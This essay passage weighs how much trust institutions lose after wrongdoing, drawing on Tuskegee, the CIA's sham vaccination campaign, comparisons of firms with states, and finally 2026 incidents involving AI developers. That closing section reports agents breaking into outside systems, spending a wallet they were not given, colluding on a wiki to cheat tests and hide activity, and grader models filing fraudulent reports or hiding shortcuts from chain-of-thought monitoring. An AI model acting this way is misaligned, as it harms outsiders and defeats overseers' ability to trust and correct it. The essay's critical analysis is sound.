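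In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2016), Alsan and Wanamaker asked whether the 1972 news about the Tuskegee study drove other Black men away from doctors. They expected the effect to be strongest among men who resembled the victims and lived near them. So they compared older Black men with white men and with Black women, before and after 1972, and checked whether the gaps changed more near Tuskegee than far away. This design removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone in a particular place, or for Black men equally across the country.

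After 1972, living about 700 kilometres closer to Tuskegee was associated with roughly one fewer doctor's visit a year for older Black men, a fall of 20 to 30 per cent. Their visits to dentists did not fall, which suggests that they were avoiding doctors in particular. Living about 800 kilometres closer was associated with a 5 to 9 per cent rise in their death rate from chronic diseases such as cancer and heart disease. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would be about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

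Some of their checks are less reassuring. They repeated the analysis of doctor visits using the distance to the centre of each other state, and about one state in twelve gave an effect at least as large as Tuskegee's. Some states are close to Tuskegee, so this may be less damaging than it sounds. When they looked only at the South, the fall in visits was about as large but no longer statistically significant. Men who lived nearer to Tuskegee were also more likely to mistrust doctors, but the survey didn't include this question until 1998, so we can't tell whether they already felt that way before 1972.

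Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reexamines the argument and the data. He finds it plausible that the Tuskegee study made Black Americans mistrust doctors, but concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and have no credible evidence that the study raised Black men's death rate. The figure of 1.5 years is therefore disputed and should not be quoted as the known harm from lost trust.

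### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In March 2011, a Pakistani doctor working for the CIA began a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad. The CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound there, and it wanted DNA from the children inside to confirm this. The health workers the doctor hired did not know what the campaign was for. The *Guardian* reported the story that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban, who had long claimed that polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims, now also told parents that vaccinators were spies.

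Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, used a household survey covering 18,795 young children to measure the effect on vaccination. They compared children born after the story broke with children who were already past the age at which parents usually decide about vaccines. They also tested whether vaccination fell further in districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election, since parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's message.

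The share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent, for each standard deviation of extra support for Islamist parties. The falls for measles vaccine and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus were almost as large. Districts also had about 0.8 more polio cases a year for each standard deviation of extra support, close to the average for a district. Parents in districts with high Islamist support became less likely to take a sick child to a doctor.

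Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked official records of polio campaigns and found no sign that vaccinators had stopped going to hostile districts, which is the obvious rival explanation for the fall in vaccination. Polio vaccination also fell by about 3 percentage points more among girls than among boys. A shortage of vaccinators would not explain that difference, but the sterilisation rumour would, because it was mostly about girls.

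This study is more convincing than the one on Tuskegee, but it measures something narrower. Because it compares districts, it would miss any fall in vaccination that was the same everywhere. It also can't cleanly separate the effect of the CIA's deception from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. The mainstream media covered the CIA story thoroughly, yet vaccination fell most where few people followed or trusted those media, so the Taliban's propaganda probably did much of the damage. Its false story about all the other vaccination campaigns was easier to believe because one campaign really had been fake.

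The effect weakened among children born after the middle of 2012. By then, vaccinators had begun to bring in local religious leaders and show parents religious rulings in favour of vaccines, though nobody has shown that this caused the weakening.

The loss of trust did the CIA very little harm. Parents stopped trusting Pakistani health workers who had deceived nobody, and the children who caught polio had no part in the decision. An unvaccinated child can also infect the neighbours' children, a harm to others that the simple rule leaves out.

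### The case for distrust

Keeping people's trust is not always good for them, although these studies might suggest that institutions should do almost anything to keep it. The men in the Tuskegee study had trusted the Public Health Service for years, and many of them died without treatment for a disease it could have cured. They and the hospital's third patient would have been better off with more distrust.

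Hardin argued that liberal government grew out of distrust. David Hume advised people who design constitutions to suppose that every man is a knave, though he did not think that everyone was. James Madison similarly defended the separation of powers as a way for ambitious officials to keep one another in check. In Hardin's view, most citizens know far too little about officials to have good reason to trust them, so a government should be able to work well without that trust. The medical examiners who now review deaths in England and Wales fit this tradition.

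The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy gives distrust a more active role in *(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015). She uses "distrust" to mean a confident belief that others will not act justly. Her main example is Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. King had concluded that white moderates, who kept telling Black Americans to wait, would not do what justice required on their own. That conclusion gave him and others a reason to march instead of waiting, and Krishnamurthy argues that such distrust helps protect a democracy from tyranny.

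Her argument supports speaking up more than leaving. If each patient leaves for the next town without complaining, the managers may never learn why, and the patients who remain are no safer. The nurse distrusted her managers and wrote to the regulator, which protected everyone. The argument also depends on the distrust being accurate. King had years of broken promises as evidence, but the Pakistani Taliban also urged people to distrust the powerful, and children caught polio as a result.

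Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, apply similar ideas to technology companies and their regulators. They want people to trust a company only as far as it deserves, which can vary by activity and by group of people. They think distrust is reasonable when a company consults people only for show, picks experts who already agree with it, or releases information too late for anyone to use.

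One of Alfano and Huijts's examples is a Dutch plan, involving Shell, to store carbon dioxide underground. Local people had no formal say in it. Others dismissed their genuine fears as emotional, and information about local costs and benefits came late. Critics claimed that a professor's unfavourable report had been kept out of the decision. All this is a good reason to demand an independent assessment rather than take the planners' word that the gas wouldn't leak, though it isn't evidence that it would have. Alfano and Huijts go further and say that when companies and governments make no serious effort to earn trust, citizens may reasonably act to stop a risky technology. That seems right for protests and votes, but forcing a company to stop requires the same stronger grounds as closing a hospital.

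A distrusted company gains little by insisting that it means well. Alfano and Huijts cite research in which people trusted companies less when the companies gave environmental reasons for storing carbon dioxide than when the reasons fitted the companies' presumed motives. People thought better of information that an oil company and an environmental group had produced together. The hospital's board might therefore ask the families' solicitor to co-sign its report on the deaths.

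### When distrust is unfair

D'Cruz thinks philosophers have focused too much on the risks of trusting people and too little on the risks of distrusting them. In *Humble Trust* (2019), he argues that distrust often falls on people who have done nothing to deserve it, and that it tends to confirm itself. Suppose patients start treating an honest midwife as a liar. She may become guarded, or see little point in being open with people who won't believe her, and so tell them only what she must. They will then take this as a sign that she is hiding something. Denrell's point was that people who wrongly avoid someone never discover their mistake. D'Cruz adds that their distrust can eventually make that person untrustworthy.

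Contempt can also make a whole hospital worse. If the town despises everyone who works there, the nurses who can easily find other jobs will leave. The hospital may have to replace them with temporary staff who don't know the wards, and care will get worse. People in the town will then say the worse care proves they were right.

D'Cruz recommends humility about both trust and distrust, rather than trust in everyone. This means asking whether a feeling of distrust comes from evidence or from fear and prejudice. The man with the bad hip might ask whether he would be as suspicious of the orthopaedic team if its surgeons had gone to his old school.

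Hardin and D'Cruz disagree less than they seem to. Hume's advice is about positions of power, and checking everyone in a position accuses nobody. A medical examiner who reviews every death does not insult an honest doctor, as she would if she reviewed only the deaths certified by doctors with foreign names. So people who want to guard against another concealment without being unfair to the midwife should usually ask for more oversight of everyone before they suspect her in particular. Oversight has drawbacks too, and O'Neill has argued that too many targets and audits can distort the work of the professionals they are supposed to keep honest.

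### Different histories, different stakes

Two people can hear the same news, reason well and still withdraw different amounts of trust. One reason is that they start with different evidence. Suppose a woman from a poor estate remembers the hospital brushing off her mother's complaints. Before counting its ten clean years, she puts the chance that it is careless at one in three, while the man put it at one in ten. After the concealment, she forecasts a 6.9 per cent chance of another in the coming year, and he forecasts 3.7 per cent. If *L* is 20 times *b* for both of them, their limit is 4.8 per cent, so he should stay and she should leave.

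She may also doubt that the ten years were clean for people like her, because perhaps the inspectors never asked anyone on the estate. Black Americans had similar reasons to read the news from Tuskegee differently from white Americans. According to *Medical mistrust in racial minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, doctors had tried out untested medicines on enslaved people, and the Public Health Service had chosen Black men for its study. A white man in Alabama who learned of the study could reasonably think that no doctor would do that to him.

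Good experiences can have the opposite effect. Alsan and Wanamaker found that, among Black men living near Tuskegee, nonveterans cut back on seeing doctors more than veterans did. They suggest that veterans had already dealt with doctors often enough to form their own opinion of them. If so, the veterans had more evidence about how doctors would treat them, and it wasn't naive of them to cut back less.

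People also differ in how well they can recover from misplaced trust. Alfano and Huijts suggest relying on someone in a small way to find out what they are like, but say this is sensible only for people with the resources to cope with being let down. A man with savings can let the hospital remove a mole, see how honestly the staff answer his questions, and pay for a private hip operation if he is dissatisfied. A cleaner who loses a day's wages with every appointment can't test the hospital this way. She may have to choose between trusting it with something important and avoiding it altogether, and neither choice shows that she is gullible or paranoid.

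But a painful history makes a suspicion reasonable only when it bears on that suspicion. After July 2011, a mother in Abbottabad had good reason to wonder whether a stranger who wanted a sample of her child's blood was really a health worker, but no new reason to think that polio vaccine would sterilise her daughter. She could have refused the blood sample and still accepted the polio drops, which the child only has to swallow.

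## Where comparisons between states and private firms fail

So far it has not mattered who owns the hospital. Suppose a company does, and the company's lawyer makes a new argument for patience by comparing the company to a state. Police in decent countries sometimes frame innocent people, and soldiers sometimes kill civilians. Citizens prosecute those responsible and demand reforms, but hardly anyone concludes that the country should do without a government. The lawyer thinks a decent firm that does something terrible once a decade deserves the same treatment.

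His argument succeeds only if the reasons for being patient with a decent state also apply to a decent firm. Some of those reasons have little to do with how well the state behaves. People need a state, most can't easily leave it, and voters can replace the government without abolishing the state. Even a perfect analogy would show only that the hospital may stay open, which doesn't mean the man with the bad hip should keep his appointment.

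### What the institution is for

The best reason to be patient with the hospital is that people need it. In *Legitimacy and Institutional Purpose*, Adams explains why need matters by sorting institutions' purposes into the morally forbidden, the merely permitted and the required. An institution with a morally required purpose may run greater risks, and even violate some rights, without losing its right to function.

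Adams gives the example of Jane, an ambulance driver. She can justify driving far above the speed limit when she has a badly injured patient in the back, but not for fun, although she is equally likely to hit someone in either case. Adams reasons similarly that any system of courts and prisons will sometimes punish innocent people, which is a grave wrong, but if that were enough to make the system illegitimate, no human system could be legitimate. A body that locked people up for some trivial purpose would have no such defence, even if it made just as few mistakes.

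How much leeway an institution gets for having a mandatory purpose depends on the alternatives. Adams imagines moving the best American hospital of the mid-nineteenth century to the present day, with the same equipment and medical knowledge. In its own time, the hospital could have been legitimate even though it had no effective treatment for cancer. It would not be legitimate today, because we could fairly easily set up something much better. So an institution with a mandatory purpose can lose its legitimacy without getting worse. Adams also allows that some institutions are so bad that people should leave a mandatory task undone rather than rely on them.

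Adams thinks alternatives are irrelevant when an institution's purpose is optional. If the only maker of a certain hair dye keeps poisoning its workers, it can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody else makes that shade, because people can do without it. Optional purposes aren't suspect in themselves. A grocer and an extortion ring may both be after money, but the grocer trades fairly while the ring threatens people. A dye maker that doesn't violate anyone's rights badly enough to forfeit its own rights may carry on, even if it is inefficient or does some harm, but it can't ask for extra leeway.

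On this account, the hospital deserves some leeway because it treats emergencies, and it would deserve the same leeway if a church or the state owned it. A state that runs a lottery deserves no more leeway for the lottery than the dye maker does for its dye. Most firms sell things that people could do without or buy elsewhere, so a grave wrong usually counts more against a firm than against a court system.

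The leeway should cover only risks that come with the job. Jane may speed on her way to the hospital but not on her way home, and if she hits a cyclist, she may not hide it. A court can convict an innocent woman after a fair trial because witnesses make honest mistakes, but an officer who plants evidence on her exposes her to an unnecessary danger. Similarly, the hospital could have treated every stroke patient in town without falsifying any causes of death.

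The difficulty of the job also matters. Adams would not call a modern hospital illegitimate for failing to cure every cancer, but he would if it couldn't mend broken bones. Telling a family why someone died may be painful, but its difficulty is much closer to that of setting a bone than curing cancer.

Adams's view awkwardly implies that if the company bought the hospital in the next town and closed it, the company could do more wrong than before without losing its right to function, because patients would have no alternative nearby. The regulator could block the purchase. If she didn't, she could help someone else open a new hospital, but she would have to put up with more from the company until the new hospital opened. Adams does say that concentrating power in one institution needs justification because it puts other people at risk, and that the case against it grows with the power. The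 purchase would therefore give the company more to justify and more leeway, and his account does not settle which effect is greater.

### Who can leave

Customers can leave most firms far more easily than citizens can leave a country. As far as customers are concerned, this makes a firm's wrongdoing a weaker reason to close the firm and a stronger reason to stop using it. Someone who learns that the dye maker hid complaints about burns can buy another brand, and nobody has to shut the factory to protect her. A citizen who learns that her government hid something similar would have to give up her home, her job and perhaps her language to escape it, so she has reason to put up with wrongs from a state that she need not accept from a firm.

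Hirschman thought that the fear of losing customers could make managers improve, but he also saw that the customers who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, often leave first. After the scandal, the patients who read inspection reports and write to the board may be the first to register in the next town, and the managers would then hear from fewer of their best-informed critics. Customers also cannot leave over a wrong they don't know about, and the hospital lost no patients during the months of concealment.

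Employees find it harder to leave than customers do. González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, points out that employees who quit may face unemployment or be barred by contract from joining a competitor, and that workers who face discrimination everywhere gain little from having many employers to choose from. He accepts that emigrating is usually harder than changing jobs, but denies that easy exit makes unchecked power acceptable when people live under it day after day. He imagines two equally ruthless dictators, one of whom lets people leave the country. Her subjects are luckier, but she is still a dictator whose power needs checks.

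He also compares firms with towns, as the political scientist Robert Dahl did before him. Moving to another town is much easier than emigrating, yet mayors need checks on their power as much as presidents do. Likewise, a town council that hid lead in the drinking water could not excuse itself by saying that residents were free to move.

A firm can harm bystanders, who have no business to withdraw from it. A family living downwind of a chemical works may never have bought anything from it, so they can't protect themselves from a gas leak by switching brands. They also had no chance to accept or refuse the danger, as a patient does before an anaesthetic. Similarly, if a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack, the victims may never have used the model.

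A firm is in much the same position towards bystanders as a state is towards its subjects, except that subjects can often vote. A wrong that exposes bystanders to grave danger should therefore count at least as heavily against a firm as against a state, even if the firm's customers are free to leave. Such a wrong is also a stronger reason to use force, because bystanders are protected only if someone makes the firm stop.

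### Who must obey

States tell people what to do and use force against those who refuse. Firms don't have this power over their customers, which makes a state's wrongdoing worse in one respect. A guard who beats a prisoner is attacking someone the state has locked in with him. A barber who punches a customer also commits a serious crime, but the customer was free to leave. If this difference were all that mattered, one could argue that firms deserve more patience than states.

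Political theorists who compare firms with states mostly have employees in mind, and employees have to obey their employers. The comparison is old. According to González-Ricoy, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone called corporations "little republics", and early ones such as the East India Company could imprison people and wage war. In 1985 Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a firm. Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended the comparison in 2016 against six objections, including the objection that workers consent to their jobs and can leave them.

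The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls a workplace a private government if the people in charge can give orders and punish disobedience while the workers have no say in how that power is used. She compares unregulated firms to small dictatorships. Managers may listen to employees' phone calls, change their orders without notice, and punish them for what they post online in their own time.

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz claimed in 1972 that bosses have no authority. They compared telling an employee to type a letter to telling a grocer to sell you a particular brand of tuna, since either side can end the arrangement. González-Ricoy replies that a boss who sacks a worker removes her from the firm, while a worker who quits leaves her boss in his post.

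The philosopher Jan Narveson made the better objection that a state can send armed men to people who disobey it and a firm can't. González-Ricoy agrees that a power to use force needs stricter controls, but he thinks other powers need controls too. Citizens should have a say when a state makes a public apology or decides what to do with its own land, even though it threatens nobody by doing so. And an employer who threatens to sack someone may be threatening her with poverty. Narveson's point still limits the comparison, because a firm can forbid its staff to wear a crucifix at work but can't ban Christianity.

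Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't help the lawyer. González-Ricoy uses it to argue for more restrictions on firms: predictable rules, civil liberties at work, and managers who must answer to the people they direct. He thinks economic efficiency should influence the form of these restrictions, but he doesn't think it defeats the case for them. The theatre nurse could use the comparison in the same way. If the hospital wants the patience people show decent states, it should have given her what a decent state gives its critics, such as a safe way to report her superiors and a fair hearing if they tried to dismiss her. A firm that sacks anyone who complains is more like a dictatorship, and people don't usually excuse a dictatorship's crimes as occasional lapses.

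### Who can put things right

When a democratic government does something terrible, voters can replace it at the next election while keeping the state itself. Patients of a for-profit hospital can't vote out its board, and the shareholders who can may have profited from the wrongdoing. Many countries also let citizens request government documents, whereas people can seldom see a firm's internal memos unless a court or regulator obtains them.

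Both differences should make people less patient with firms. If outsiders see less of a firm's conduct than of a state's, they learn less from a clean record and should suspect more undiscovered wrongs for each one they know about. But this depends on the state. The Tuskegee doctors worked for a democratic government, and their study went on for forty years before newspapers exposed it.

One could argue that firms answer to the state, whereas a state has nobody above it. Christopher McMahon made a similar argument, that voters already control firms because they elect the people who make company law. González-Ricoy objects that a majority could also vote to appoint an all-powerful president for life, who would be unaccountable even though voters had chosen the arrangement. A firm's managers also make many decisions that the law leaves to them.

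When a firm has done wrong, the strength of McMahon's point depends on how effective the regulator is. A regulator who can inspect any file without warning gives people some reason for patience, because she can find out whether the wrong has stopped. The regulator in this town learned about the deaths from a nurse's letter, so her existence is a poor reason to think the hospital would have corrected itself.

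Some firms also make rules for people who are neither their staff nor their customers. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) describes how social media companies decide whose posts people see, search companies influence what people can find out, and AI companies write rules that determine what their models will say to people worldwide. He argues that these companies exercise a kind of public power without anything the public recognises as permission.

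Social media companies have tried to gain acceptance by copying public institutions. They write rules in legal language and offer appeals. Meta also set up its Oversight Board, which, like a court, reviews decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

Nobody elects a newspaper editor, but a reader who dislikes what she prints can buy a different paper. A plumber whose customers all use the same search engine can't escape its rankings by using another one himself. If the search company secretly pushes him off the first page because he criticised it, he can neither escape the wrong nor vote against it. That should count more heavily against the company than the same spite would against a local paper.

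Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean public belief, so his evidence that people doubt these companies' authority does not show that the companies lack the moral standing to operate. His proposals would still help people judge a wrong. He wants bodies the public already accepts as authoritative to make the most important rules, companies to explain those rules in terms ordinary people understand, and independent reviewers to be able to correct both a decision and the rule behind it. If the plumber could take his complaint to such a reviewer, people would have more reason to treat the company's spite as a lapse that somebody could put right.

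Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and approving loans, and don't claim that the systems are persons. Their approach may help lawmakers see where power lies, but it could also let the hospital's lawyer blame an AI system as he would a single bad employee. If a bank's software rejects every applicant from a poor estate, he might say that the software did it, even though the bank's staff chose the software, decided how much to test it, and either looked into the first complaints or ignored them.

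### The profit motive

Wanting to make money is not wrong in itself, but it gives managers a reason to cut corners and hide the results. The usual defence of profit, which González-Ricoy sets out, is that competing firms serve the public without meaning to. They learn from prices what people want, and those that supply it cheaply make money. This defence holds only if buyers know what they are getting, firms pay for the damage they do to others, and no firm is powerful enough to set its own terms.

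Competition for profit benefits the public only when firms can't make money by hiding dangers or imposing them on others. Serious safety wrongs tend to break this condition. A manufacturer that hides a faulty valve makes money because its buyers don't know about the fault, and a chemical works that skips repairs leaves its neighbours to bear most of the danger. So a firm that has secretly endangered people can't appeal to the general benefits of the market.

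States do terrible things without seeking profit, as in the Tuskegee study and the CIA's fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan. Officials may hide a wrong to win an election, protect a career or defeat an enemy. The profit motive therefore doesn't show that firms are generally worse than states, but it helps people tell which of a firm's wrongs are likely to happen again.

Suppose the hospital cut safety checks on its anaesthetic machines to pay a higher dividend. Replacing the managers wouldn't remove the cause, because the shareholders would still want the dividend and would choose the next managers. If a manager had instead altered a patient's notes out of friendship for the surgeon, his departure would remove most of the cause. A wrong that made money for the firm should therefore reduce trust more than one that cost it money, unless someone has since made that kind of wrong unprofitable.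 Fines can do this only if they are large enough to offset the profit from wrongs the regulator never catches.

### Someone less careful would build it

Some people who run AI companies say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, but that they should build it because someone less careful would otherwise build it first. If they are right, an AI developer is more like a state or the only hospital in town than like the dye maker, because preventing a catastrophe is necessary. Closing the developer after serious wrongdoing might leave everyone in more danger.

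Adams doesn't discuss AI developers. But on his account, together with the limits on leeway described above, the claim would earn a developer extra leeway only if all of these were true:

1. The developer's real purpose is to prevent harm from AI, even when that costs it money.
2. Others would build AI that is at least as dangerous if the developer stopped.
3. The developer is more careful than they are.
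4. Its taking part makes the world safer overall.
5. No law, treaty or other institution could feasibly do the job better.
6. The wrong came from a risk that the developer had to run to do the job.

People can't tell a developer's real purpose from its mission statement. Adams points out that the Ku Klux Klan professed a desire for justice and brotherly love in its 1921 constitution. Purposes can also change, as when a common market for certain goods gradually became the European Union. A company that began by trying to make AI safe could become one that mainly sells it, without changing its mission statement. The company would give better evidence of its purpose by delaying a profitable product because of a danger that outsiders had not noticed.

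Even a sincere and careful developer may not make the world safer. Suppose that if it stays out, there is a 90 per cent chance that a careless rival builds the technology, and a 10 per cent chance that the rival then causes a disaster. The overall risk is 9 per cent. Suppose the careful developer would cause a disaster only 2 per cent of the time. If it took the rival's place, the risk would fall from 9 to 2 per cent. But if the careful developer builds the technology while the rival remains as likely to build it as before, and their disasters are independent, the chance of at least one is

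1 − (0.98 × 0.91) ≈ 0.108

or nearly 11 per cent. The careful developer has made things worse, although it is much safer than its rival. If its entry also makes the rival certain to go ahead, the risk is nearly 12 per cent. To make the world safer, it would have to bring the risk from its rival down from 9 per cent to about 7 per cent or less. (These figures are invented.) It might do this by discovering safety methods that the rival adopts, or by showing legislators what they can reasonably require. But it might also have the opposite effect, by making discoveries that the rival copies or by giving the rival a reason to hurry.

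The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do it with more enthusiasm. Williams thought it too simple to say that George should obviously take the job, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. George has a better excuse than most AI developers would. There is only one job, so he keeps the other man out by taking it, whereas a new AI company usually leaves its rivals in business.

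Another objection is that every developer can claim to be more careful than the others. If five companies each say they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and each has a financial reason to believe its own claim. Outsiders can't give all five leeway on that basis. They need someone independent to compare how the companies test their models, what they do when they find a danger, and whether they keep their promises.

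The claim also argues only against stopping one developer by itself. A government could stop all the developers in its territory at once, or hold them all to the same standard. Adams notes that there may be good reasons to forbid a whole type of economic institution because of its overall effects, even if no single example is objectionable. A developer can fairly reply that its government has no control over rivals abroad and that a treaty might take many years, as long as this remains true. But a developer that really fears its rivals should welcome rules that would bind them too. If it campaigns against such rules merely because they would also bind it, people have reason to doubt that it believes its own argument.

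The developer's best response is that nobody can prove what its rivals would do, and that demanding proof would be unreasonable. Jane doesn't know for certain that her patient will die if she keeps to the speed limit. Good evidence is enough to justify her speeding, and it should be enough for the developer too.

But other people appointed Jane, trained her, gave her rules for when she may speed, and will investigate if she hits anyone. A developer that has decided for itself that the world needs it, and that sets the limits on its own risks, has no such authority. It could answer that a passer-by may also speed to hospital with an injured stranger in an emergency. He may, but only until an ambulance arrives. If he kept doing it for years, made a living from it and refused to take a driving test, people would be right to stop him.

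A failed claim doesn't take away a developer's right to operate, but the developer gets no more leeway than the dye maker and still has to answer for the risks it imposes on bystanders. If the claim succeeds, the developer may get extra leeway for risks it had to run, such as releasing a model that was dangerous in a way no test at the time could have revealed. It gets none for hiding a test result from a regulator, because that protected nobody from the developer's rivals. Being needed also doesn't make a developer honest. If people can't do without it, they have more reason to insist on inspecting it, because they couldn't respond to the next wrong by closing it.

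## Judging AI developers by their safety failures

In 2026 several AI developers had to explain why their *agents* had misbehaved. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by searching websites or writing and running code. Some agents broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. To decide how much this should reduce their trust in the developers, people first have to work out whether the developers did anything wrong.

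### When a model's misbehaviour is its developer's wrong

Researchers call it *misalignment* when a model ignores its instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. A developer can therefore always truthfully say that it never intended the result. The hospital's managers could say the same about the third patient's death, but that didn't clear them of recklessness. People should likewise ask what a developer's staff knew about the danger and what they did about it.

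In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that agents whose hacking skills it had been testing had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used one of OpenAI's file-sharing services to swap advice, first on cheating in the test and getting onto the internet, and then on attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it weeks later.

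OpenAI had general warnings that something like this could happen. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects evidence that agents often cheat on tests, reason in writing about how to fool the grader, and sometimes do so when their instructions forbid it. (MIRI is a research institute that wants governments to halt the race to build superhuman AI.) Every developer had such warnings, which are a little like the anonymous note saying that surgery is a mess.

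OpenAI also had a much more specific warning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company's security researchers investigated, closed the gap that the agents had used, and let the tests resume. The agents then found other ways onto the internet. People who could have stopped the tests received this warning in time to do so, which makes OpenAI at least negligent. OpenAI would have been reckless if those people had realised that the agents might attack outsiders, but it says they failed to grasp the wider implications of what they had found.

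Developers also choose what to reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program fails to detect cheating, training can reinforce it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks this may explain the attack on Hugging Face. In another OpenAI case, an agent got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, and OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the answers correct. Developers share the blame for cheating they reward, as a school would if it paid pupils for high marks and seldom checked for copying.

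Releasing a model to the public is a separate decision, and people should judge it by what the developer knew at the time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its own evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out in words, can reveal about misbehaviour. OpenAI published this finding, so customers could take it into account. But if an Astra agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the stranger will have had no say in whether to take that risk. OpenAI therefore owed it to outsiders to have some other way of catching misbehaving agents in place before it released the model.

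### Cases that differ in kind

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a web page for reports of misalignment, which listed 19 cases by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, a model in development wrote itself hidden notes about concealing errors from users. In October, a model that OpenAI was using as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

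Most of these cases seem to have done outsiders little damage, but several have related causes. OpenAI was training and testing very persistent agents with access to the live internet, and it relied on software that didn't reliably detect cheating. It says it has since cut off that access during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all such work. Those changes address the causes, so they are worth more than an apology, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word for them.

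*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry essay by a critic, describes a longer pattern of at least three separate failures in how OpenAI trained its models to behave. In the first, OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began to flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew an update. Three failures suggest that OpenAI has been slow to learn, but they don't show that it is worse than its rivals. Agents linked to Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot have also been involved in breaches since May 2026, according to the Indian Express. If careful developers' agents break out nearly as often as careless developers' agents do, a breakout has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is better evidence about the technology than about the company.

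The breach of an Australian health portal raises a different question, about what OpenAI did once it knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

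OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since its review covered billions of runs. But Services Australia could have started closing the hole in its server before the investigation was finished, and until it closed the hole, anyone else who found it could have used it.

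Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These judgements are compatible because, although the agent did little harm and OpenAI had not meant it to break in, the company chose when and how to warn the agency.

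OpenAI's silence about a German website is the hardest of its failures to excuse. From late May 2026, its agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant site that anyone could edit, and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. They used it to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding what they were doing. OpenAI confirmed this only in September, after outside researchers published their findings and Reuters reported them. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks but executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said it hadn't disclosed the episode because the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

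How bad OpenAI's silence was depends on when it learned about the wiki. The employees' account suggests August. But the outside researchers found that computers linked to OpenAI had visited the wiki in June, after which the agents' posts fell sharply. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI knew before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If he is right, OpenAI had another specific warning before that attack and kept it from people who could have checked their own sites. If it learned only in August, it still said nothing while it prepared to release Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to tell them.

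This was a lesser wrong than the hospital's concealment, because nobody died because of it and nobody has shown that OpenAI lied. But in both cases, the people who had the evidence chose to keep it from outsiders.

Google's failure that autumn was nearly the opposite. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. This matters because overseers read the reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI had warned in 2025 that such penalties could teach models to hide their intentions, so Google had reason to guard against the mistake. The mistake was a failure of competence with no known victims outside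 the company. Google could probably have kept it secret, so publishing it is good evidence of honesty.

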